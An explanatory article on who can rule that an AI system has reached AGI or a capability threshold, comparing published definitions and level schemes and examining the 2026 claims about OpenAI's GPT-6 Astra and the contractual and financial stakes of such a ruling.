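# Who Decides That an AI System Has Reached AGI or a New Capability Level

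## What a ruling on AGI or a capability level involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). For years, whether a machine had reached AGI mattered mainly to researchers. It now also matters to companies that have written AGI into contracts, people who bet on its arrival, and developers whose safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires new precautions. No organization is generally accepted as the judge of whether a system has reached AGI or one of these thresholds.

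A person can claim in one sentence that an AI system has reached AGI. OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia each did so after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Such a claim is a declaration when a developer or its representative makes it. A ruling is a decision on the claim by an adjudicator, a person or body that either holds the job of deciding it or has taken on that job without being appointed.

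A ruling needs a standard (the conditions a system must meet), evidence of whether the system meets them, a judge to compare the evidence with the standard, and a consequence, which may be a payment, a safety precaution, a settled bet or only a headline. Often one of these parts is missing. For instance, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. That is a large consequence, but the charter's only standard is an example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements. The charter doesn't specify who would estimate that chance.

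*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that comparisons of AGI definitions routinely leave out the question of authority. It proposes auditing each definition by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies systems against it, who checks the result from outside, and who may revise it. On this view, a definition may be good even if its author profits from a particular verdict, but that interest counts against using it as a public standard.

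Seven kinds of adjudicator have done some of this work or could do it:

- A contractual panel rules for the parties that appoint it. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on one in October 2025 and abolished it in April 2026.
- A developer can rule on its own system through its board or officers, which is self-certification.
- A forecasting platform settles questions and bets under resolution criteria, conditions that someone writes down beforehand.
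- A benchmark owner, such as the ARC Prize Foundation, runs a test and verifies the scores.
- A third-party certifier examines a system from outside and attests that it meets a standard.
- A court may have to decide what "AGI" means when the parties to a lawsuit disagree about it.
- A learned society can review the public evidence and publish an opinion that binds no one, as the AGI Society did for Astra.

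### Published definitions and level schemes

Any of these adjudicators would first need a definition, and the published ones differ widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one that requires AGI to "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate.

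OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that needed constant supervision could fit the looser wording but would not qualify under the charter. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

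Google DeepMind has a level scheme, a published scale that sorts systems into ordered levels. *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), classifies systems by performance and generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. The wording below is from the September 2025 revision, in which Level 4 is "Exceptional" (formerly "Virtuoso").

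| Level | Performance required | A narrow example | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | General Non-AI |
| 1, Emerging | "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" | simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI |
| 2, Competent | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults" | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
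| 4, Exceptional | "at least 99th percentile of skilled adults" | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5, Superhuman | "outperforms 100% of humans" | AlphaFold | Artificial Superintelligence |

A system's level depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at a few. The grid uses the term "AGI" from Level 1 upward, and it places the 2023 version of ChatGPT at Level 1. Someone who announces AGI based on this grid may therefore be claiming very little. Morris and colleagues suggest that Level 2 fits many earlier definitions best, while OpenAI's charter definition is closer to Level 4. If they are right, two judges testing for "AGI" could be using different thresholds, one at the 50th percentile and the other at the 99th.

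The grid defines performance much more exactly than generality. Morris and colleagues list no tasks and decline to set a pass mark, such as 90% of a benchmark, because they consider the right proportion an open research question. They note that a negative ruling is easier than a positive one, since a judge need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has only two grades of generality, narrow and general, and propose five based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

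OpenAI has a level scheme too, though outsiders know it from the press. In July 2024 the company showed staff five levels, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of a document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots: "AI with conversational language"
2. Reasoners: "human-level problem-solving"
3. Agents: "systems that can take actions"
4. Innovators: "AI that can aid in invention"
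5. Organizations: "AI that can do the work of an organization"

Quartz reported slightly fuller versions of two of the levels, in which a Reasoner matches a person with a doctorate but no tools, and an Agent can act for a user for "several days". The list in Axios does not mark any level as the start of AGI.

The most detailed standard scores AI systems in ten domains, each worth 10 points. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning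 and 6 for auditory processing. It got 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 3 for speed, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

Critics focus on GPT-5's zero for memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten domain percentages) would reduce GPT-5's 57% to 0%, because one factor is zero. Raising the memory storage score to 10% would bring the geometric mean to about 49% and the arithmetic mean to 58%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one choice among many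 and that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores.

There are no official scores for 2026 models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected in April that GPT-5.4 would beat the older figure, especially on memory, if it ran in an agentic harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and its memory between requests, and manages its context. The standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues is long and specific, but it has no designated grader. Anyone may do the grading, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could publish different scores.

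Google DeepMind's later framework partly fills that gap. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties of their own and want a hidden test set, so that a model cannot have trained on the tasks. An independent third party would audit both the tasks and the results. The output is a profile that compares a system with a human sample on each faculty. The framework sets no threshold for AGI. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

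### Two answers for GPT-6 Astra

Two of OpenAI's standards lead to different conclusions about its own model, Astra. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, at the model's launch, that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Level 4 of OpenAI's scheme is AI that can aid in invention, so Astra is at Level 4 if a mathematical discovery counts as an invention.

The charter definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is harder to satisfy. According to figures collected by the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores give the share of tasks completed and do not compare Astra with people. Three benchmarks also do not cover most economically valuable work. A judge working from these figures would have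 to conclude that Astra has not been shown to be AGI.

Both answers rest on choices that OpenAI never wrote down, and the other definitions leave similar gaps.

| Standard | Which tasks? | Which humans? | How reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Most" valuable work, with no list and no word on physical jobs | Unstated: the typical worker or the best | Unstated |
| OpenAI's five levels | A phrase for each level | A person with a doctorate at Level 2 | "Several days" of action at Level 3, with no success rate |
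| Levels of AGI | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, with no list | Adults who have the relevant skill | A percentile, with no rule for uneven results |
| Ten-domain score | Described domain by domain, with the grader free to choose tests | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Largely the grader's decision |

The success rate required of a model can change the level it reaches. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work alone for days on jobs that span several trades. It also reports that the time Astra can work independently drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Whether Astra qualifies as an Agent, Level 3, therefore depends on how often it must succeed. Its mathematics may already qualify it for Level 4, so the judge would also have to decide whether a model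 can skip a level.

The choice of people to compare the system with matters as much. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, from the same company, prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many people in such a sample cannot program, so a mediocre programming model could score above the sample's median but below the median programmer.

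A judge must also be sure which system the evidence is about. Within days of the Astra claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an unreleased internal model produced the proposed proof and that the company then used Astra to formalize and check it. The AGI Society cautions against crediting Astra with what several systems achieved together.

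Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise across whole families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a performance-based definition. It did not pass under definitions based on capability levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency, and the economic definitions gave no result without data on whether AI had replaced workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but the pattern matches Astra's case.

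### Findings and classifications

Separating findings of fact from classifications makes much of the argument over Astra easier to follow. A finding of fact is a statement that a given system, tested in a given way, scored X, while a classification is a statement that X counts as AGI, as Level 3, or as crossing a capability threshold.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is a clear example of the first kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between requests. Both findings are correct, but neither is complete without its conditions. With the standard harness at low reasoning effort, the score was 17.5%. Findings can also change.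 ARC Prize revised five of its Astra metrics after the launch, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize then called the result meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The research firm Forrester drew the opposite conclusion from the same two scores in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester's own definition, published in August 2025, has three required abilities (self-learning, collaboration and tool-building) and four stages. Forrester judged that Astra had reached the lowest stage, but acknowledged that the model loses what it learns at the end of a run and that collaboration was its weak point.

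The two organizations disagree about the standard for AGI, not about any score. Running the games again would settle a dispute over whether 62.7% was right, but not the dispute over whether Astra is AGI. Making a finding requires access to the system and skill in testing, while making a classification requires a standard that the affected parties accept. Forrester could therefore issue a classification without testing anything itself.

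A contract or safety policy can set a rule in advance for turning a measurement into a ruling. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) works through an example with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The rule calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the gain in score by the time between two releases, and it skips any earlier model released less than three months before the new one. It therefore excludes Anthropic's previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152, and compares Mythos with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. Mythos gained 16 points over Opus 4.5 in 134 days, or about 3.6 a month. Compared with Opus 4.6, it gained 9 points in 61 days, or about 4.5 a month. If the limit were 4 points a month, Mythos would exceed it only if the rule left out the three-month condition.

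## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

Nobody had agreed on such a rule for AGI when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors in its largest training run so far. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organizations got the model first and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. OpenAI announced several scores at or near the maximum, including 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

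Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), 吴 (2026) reports that Altman only came close to using the second phrase.

### What OpenAI's president said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, discussed AGI with reporters on a press call just before the launch. Their accounts overlap, and together they give most of his words:

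- He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reproduces these remarks from The New Stack, a technology news site.
- He expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added, "I think it might be about this model."
- On whether Astra qualifies, he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". In the version that Reece (2026), in *Reaching AGI*, quotes, his next words were "For me personally, I do think we're there."
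- When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".
- He ended the call with "Welcome to the AGI era."

These remarks vary in strength. An "AGI era" might begin before any particular system qualifies as AGI, and the remark about looking back is a guess at what people will later conclude. Only "we're there" is a claim that AGI exists now, and Brockman offered it as a personal view. A formal declaration would have made the claim in OpenAI's name, and a useful one would also have specified a definition and explained how Astra met it. Brockman had the chance to make a formal declaration when the reporter asked, but he stopped short of declaring Astra to be AGI on OpenAI's behalf, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026).

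Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the remarks as a historical claim, which is very different from a report that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and it had passed. He draws a comparison with the first smartphone, which began an era without having every feature of later phones. This is a fair reading of "era", but it doesn't explain the phrase "we're there".

Much of the press coverage dropped the qualifications. The headline on Fried's article attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that the company itself considered Astra the likely start of AGI. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) quoted "I think we're there" without the qualifier "for me personally". Someone settling a bet on whether OpenAI had announced AGI could have reached opposite answers depending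 on which report of the call they read.

Brockman had been less specific about which model in an interview recorded before the announcement, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought that either Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected AGI to come at a moment everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

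Brockman also came closer to stating a standard in that interview than on the press call. Asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after its training ends, he said it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes notes to itself, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. That view could change whether a system is judged to have reached AGI. GPT-5 got no points for long-term memory storage on the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues, but a judge who accepted written notes as memory might score its successors higher.

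### Huang, Marcus and Forrester

On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", without the qualifier "for me personally". He wrote that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to the reasoning model o1 and then to Astra. Huang doesn't speak for Astra's developer, but Nvidia supplies much of OpenAI's computing hardware. In TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'*, a columnist noted that Huang had made the claim before and thought he was trying to sell Nvidia's next generation of chips.

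The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, responded within hours. According to Forrester, he objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The second objection is about who gets to decide whether a system is AGI, so it would apply even if Astra were AGI.

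Forrester's definition of AGI requires software to learn on its own, collaborate, build tools and pursue goals autonomously across domains. Forrester had predicted that the first stage, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030. A system at that stage works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and detects gaps in its own knowledge but can't reliably fill them.

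Forrester's main evidence was Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra wrote its own Python libraries during play without being told to, which Forrester counted as tool-building. Forrester judged that Astra only just passed on self-learning. For collaboration, the first stage requires a system to clarify goals through back-and-forth with people. Forrester believes current models already do this, though unreliably.

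Forrester wrote its definition 13 months before the launch, so it can't have tailored the wording to Astra. But the definition requires autonomous action across domains, while Forrester's first stage, "competent AGI," allows close supervision within one domain. A system could therefore be "competent AGI" without meeting Forrester's own definition of AGI.

Forrester accused Marcus, in turn, of moving the goalposts. It argued that he had helped develop the ten-domain definition but then judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus set those tasks with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and according to the AGI Society, the two would accept success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester and Marcus could each cite written criteria, but the two sets led to opposite conclusions.

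### Disagreements about facts

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October 2026, reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators thought Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimization, and that opaque testing hid how reliable the model was. The criticism is a good reason to distrust 99.9% as a general measure of Astra, since the choice of harness certainly mattered on ARC-AGI-3. But earlier frontier models had scored only about 1% on that benchmark, according to Forrester, so even Astra's lower score of 62.7% is a very large improvement.

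Another complaint, raised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, was that the launch results left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. That result would be especially relevant to anyone applying the charter's definition of AGI. The omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly.

TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports that several of Anthropic's Claude models beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which Astra scored 57.2%, and on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. If Astra counted as the first AGI because of its broad knowledge, those Claude models would have at least as good a claim.

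Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if researchers didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra could check this prediction. A single failure would show that Astra doesn't meet Walsh's standard, which was whether it "has matched all human cognitive capabilities", but wouldn't settle whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

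Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, also thought it was too early to say that anyone had achieved it. His employer, Google DeepMind, had just launched an institute for essays on AGI, which he helps direct. The institute's definition of AGI, like Walsh's standard, requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Its directors wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that they "expect those gaps to be closed soon", according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Legg works for a competitor of OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral judge of Astra either, though refusing to declare AGI doesn't promote Google's own models.

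### Disagreements about the word

Other critics object to the definitions of AGI, so another test would not change their minds. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition contains a value judgment, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She said the definition favors economic output over care or ethical judgment. She also objected that OpenAI's looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans or what tools and memory the system may use.

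Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI. Her reason is that no definition or measure is stable enough to support such a judgment. That reason would count equally against a claim that Astra is definitely not AGI, so it supports withholding a verdict.

Musser found the same split among researchers who have worked on AGI for decades. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness wants a truly intelligent system to be far more compact than today's models and to learn better from much less text. The AGI Society noted that Astra used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. That is a form of efficiency, but Bach is concerned with how much data and computing power a system uses, so this result wouldn't satisfy him.

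Ben Goertzel of the SingularityNET Foundation, another early advocate of AGI, had used Astra himself. He found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. According to Fried, Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, but someone would still have to judge whether that work was creative or merely skilled. Goertzel also considers the human level "an arbitrary point", which makes the exact date of reaching it less interesting.

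The factual question is hard to separate in practice from the choice of definition, because the definition determines which facts matter. Walsh's example of the eight-year-old would be decisive under the DeepMind Institute's definition and almost irrelevant under the charter's. If a judge announced the definition first, the two sides would at least know which tests to argue about.

### The AGI Society's review

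On September 10, a week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, published the fullest attempt at an outside assessment. Neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI, so the society's reviewers collected the tests that researchers have proposed and compared Astra's public results with them. Their table lists each test, what it evaluates and how Astra did.

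The reviewers drew many of the tests from a survey presented at the society's 2020 conference. These include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation; the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home; and the Employment Test, in which a machine must do ordinary human jobs. The reviewers also considered newer benchmarks for AI agents, Atari games, robotics and self-driving cars.

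The AGI Society found that Astra had strong results in some areas. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (which OpenAI rounded to 98%) but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The table gives no Astra result for the Imitation Game or the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. For both, it refers to evidence from earlier GPT models. The society noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. A missing result does not mean that Astra failed the test.

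The reviewers also wrote, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and added that this problem predates current models. The tests in their own table measure different things. Turing proposed the Imitation Game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, while an Atari benchmark measures one kind of learning. Some tests require a robot body, although Morris and colleagues deliberately left physical tasks out of their levels. Even if every missing result were filled in, someone would still have to decide which tests count and how to combine them.

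No contract, law or safety policy gives the AGI Society the job of deciding whether Astra is AGI. The society could not make OpenAI run further tests, and apart from ARC Prize's evaluation it relied heavily on scores OpenAI had reported. Its influence depends on how careful and well informed it is, so even minor errors matter. Its review, for example, cites the Stratechery interview for "I do think we're there", but Brockman said those words on the press call.

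The society doesn't need a mandate for some of its work, such as stating that a given test has no Astra result. Anyone can check that statement, and OpenAI could answer it by publishing a result. A mandate matters more for a verdict on AGI. Forrester had none either, and readers who preferred its answer had no reason to defer to a learned society instead. The society's opinion would carry formal weight only if the parties to a contract or bet agreed beforehand to accept it, or if a court chose to rely on it.

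### Claims made before Astra

People had announced AGI well before September 2026. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that it was already here, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. They said general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. On this view, a list of things that a model does badly is weak evidence against its being AGI. Much of the criticism of Astra takes the form of such a list.

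The philosopher Edward Feser rejected the claim of human-level intelligence in his essay *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. According to *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, his main complaint is that the academics who made the claim relied on an inadequate definition of intelligence. In April, when people on social media were calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI, Todd replied that current AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others, and so fell short of the most prominent definitions.

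Todd and the *Nature* article could agree on every score and still disagree about how uneven an AGI's abilities can be. A generally intelligent person can be hopeless at chess, but few expert mathematicians fail at tasks that almost everyone else can do. Percentile scales handle this pattern poorly because they are designed to compare subjects with similar kinds of abilities.

If the *Nature* paper is right, AGI arrived at least seven months before Astra. Agüera y Arcas would put the date earlier still. Even people who believe that AGI exists propose arrival dates that are years apart.

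### Does anyone need an arbiter?

One response is that AGI has no specific arrival date. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, expects it to blend into growth that is already under way, so that nobody will be able to identify a turning point even afterwards, according to 吴. This goes further than Brockman, who expects people to settle on an approximate time in retrospect. Siegler also doubts that there will be a single moment when everything changes. If they are right, any exact date an arbiter named would be arbitrary.

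People can also make many decisions without a ruling on whether a system is AGI. Bauschard, who writes about education, judges Astra to be "proto-AGI" but thinks the label matters little for schools. A model can undermine the assumptions behind homework and exams before all philosophers accept it as AGI. Schools need to know what students can do with Astra, and employers or hospitals could ask similarly practical questions.

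Hindsight is much less useful when money or duties depend on whether AGI has arrived. A payment must have a due date, and a bet must have a closing date. A safety precaution that starts only after historians agree would probably start too late. A rule can set a date even when change is gradual. People mature gradually, for example, but the law makes them adults on a particular birthday. The choice of birthday is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone knows it in advance and can check whether it has passed. The affected parties have not accepted an equivalent rule for AGI.

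OpenAI made this more practical kind of decision about Astra at almost the same time, when it ruled that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. That threshold covers a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that the company had slowed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Unlike Brockman's remarks about AGI, the ruling applied a written description and had consequences, though one can dispute the ruling or OpenAI's fitness to make it.

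The case for an arbiter is strongest when meeting a stated condition has a set consequence. It is weaker for the word "AGI" alone, and it weakened further in April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI abolished the panel that would have had to verify an AGI declaration by OpenAI. Five months later, Brockman could tell reporters "we're there" without triggering any contractual process.

The term "AGI" can still affect people who never signed a contract. 吴 argues that announcing AGI has become a way to influence investors and markets, and that Huang's post encouraged readers to credit large-scale computing for the leap in intelligence. An adjudicator with no power to set the date of AGI's arrival could still make such announcements easier to judge by asking speakers which definition they meant and publishing a list of the tests that nobody had run.

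## Who gains and who loses from a ruling

Before choosing an adjudicator, the people affected by a ruling need to know who would benefit from each possible outcome. The easiest way to find out is to list every payment, right and duty that would change on the day someone ruled that a system was AGI, along with who gains, who loses, roughly how much, and whether either of them can influence the date. A party that stands to gain a lot and also controls the date or the evidence is a poor choice of judge.

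The timing of a declaration can matter as much as whether one happens. In the table below, a declaration is early if it comes before the evidence would persuade most outside experts, and late if it comes well after.

| Party | Early declaration | Late declaration | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Attention, recruits, perhaps a higher valuation, and release from duties that end at AGI | Regulation and liability come later, but a rival may claim AGI first | Stays bound by any contract that lasts until AGI |
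| Investor | Shares may rise, but a promised payment may fall due | More time before paying | Keeps money promised only on AGI |
| Cloud partner | Loses income or exclusive rights that end at AGI | Collects for longer | Collects until the contract expires |
| Rival | Loses prestige and perhaps customers | Has time to catch up | Can still be first |
| Regulator | Has a reason to act, but looks foolish if the claim is wrong | May act after the harm | Needs some other trigger for its powers |
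| Employee with shares | Gains if able to sell while the price is high | Gains only on shares not yet sold | Depends on ordinary business results |
| Trader | Wins a bet on an early date | Wins a bet on a later date | Wins a bet against AGI |

One company can belong in several rows. Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud partner and owned about 27% of it, a stake worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). The agreement they signed that month let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, so it was also a potential rival. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Microsoft therefore wanted OpenAI to prosper, but had reasons to hope that nobody would verify AGI soon.

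### What one year was worth under the Microsoft contract

Under terms that ended in April 2026, OpenAI had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Pluboard's *OpenAI renegotiates Microsoft partnership with $38bn revenue sharing cap* (2026) gives the share as 20%. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, based on audited accounts that Zitron saw and the *Financial Times* also checked.

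Twenty percent of $13.07 billion is about $2.6 billion. At 2025 revenue, then, verification one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $2.6 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. That is about $7 million a day. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The rate was 20% and applied to all of OpenAI's revenue. Neither company's announcement gives the rate.
- OpenAI stopped owing a share of new revenue on the day the panel verified AGI, not on the day OpenAI declared it.
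- The ruling itself did not change how much customers spent.
- A dollar saved later is worth as much as a dollar saved now. In fact, the October 2025 terms spread the payments over a longer period, which lowers the value of the saving.
- Microsoft paid nothing back.

The last assumption is wrong, because Microsoft returned roughly 20% of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, according to The Decoder. Leaked documents show that OpenAI's payments, net of that money, were $865.9 million for the first three quarters of 2025, or about $1.2 billion over a full year at the same pace. If verification had ended the payments in both directions, $1.2 billion would be the better estimate of OpenAI's yearly gain.

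Microsoft's shareholding also reduced its loss. If an extra $2.6 billion in OpenAI's accounts raised OpenAI's value by the same amount, Microsoft's 27% stake would gain about $0.7 billion, still leaving Microsoft $1.9 billion worse off.

A slow procedure can favor one side as much as a biased judge can, and the stakes grew with OpenAI's sales. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports revenue for the quarter in which OpenAI released Astra. If the old terms had still applied, a panel that spent three months examining Astra would have cost OpenAI 20% of a quarter's revenue, or about $2 billion, even if it eventually agreed that Astra was AGI.

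Besides affecting revenue, verification before 2030 would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through Azure also lasted only until AGI. But Microsoft could also gain from a declaration, because the contract limited the computing power it could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before one. Nobody has published a price for any of these rights.

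Under the April 2026 amendment, the date no longer affects OpenAI's payments. They continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Reuters (2026) cited a report by the technology news site The Information that the cap was $38 billion, but could not verify it. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. Pluboard reports that the cap could save OpenAI about $97 billion, which implies that OpenAI expected roughly $675 billion of revenue over the period.

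### Valuations, flotations and bets

A developer's valuation can change by much more than the revenue share is worth. In November 2026 OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times, so a 1% change would be $12.5 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of that month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and a 20% share of that is $10 billion.

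The two sums are not equivalent, because the revenue share is cash. A higher valuation helps the company itself only when it sells new shares, since it can then give up less ownership to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders benefit once they can sell at the higher price.

A developer that plans to go public has a particular reason to attract attention beforehand. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, while Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation in a listing planned for November 2026. But shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements, so claiming AGI in a prospectus would be riskier than giving a personal opinion on a press call. That could explain why an executive would add a phrase such as "for me personally", although ordinary caution could explain it too.

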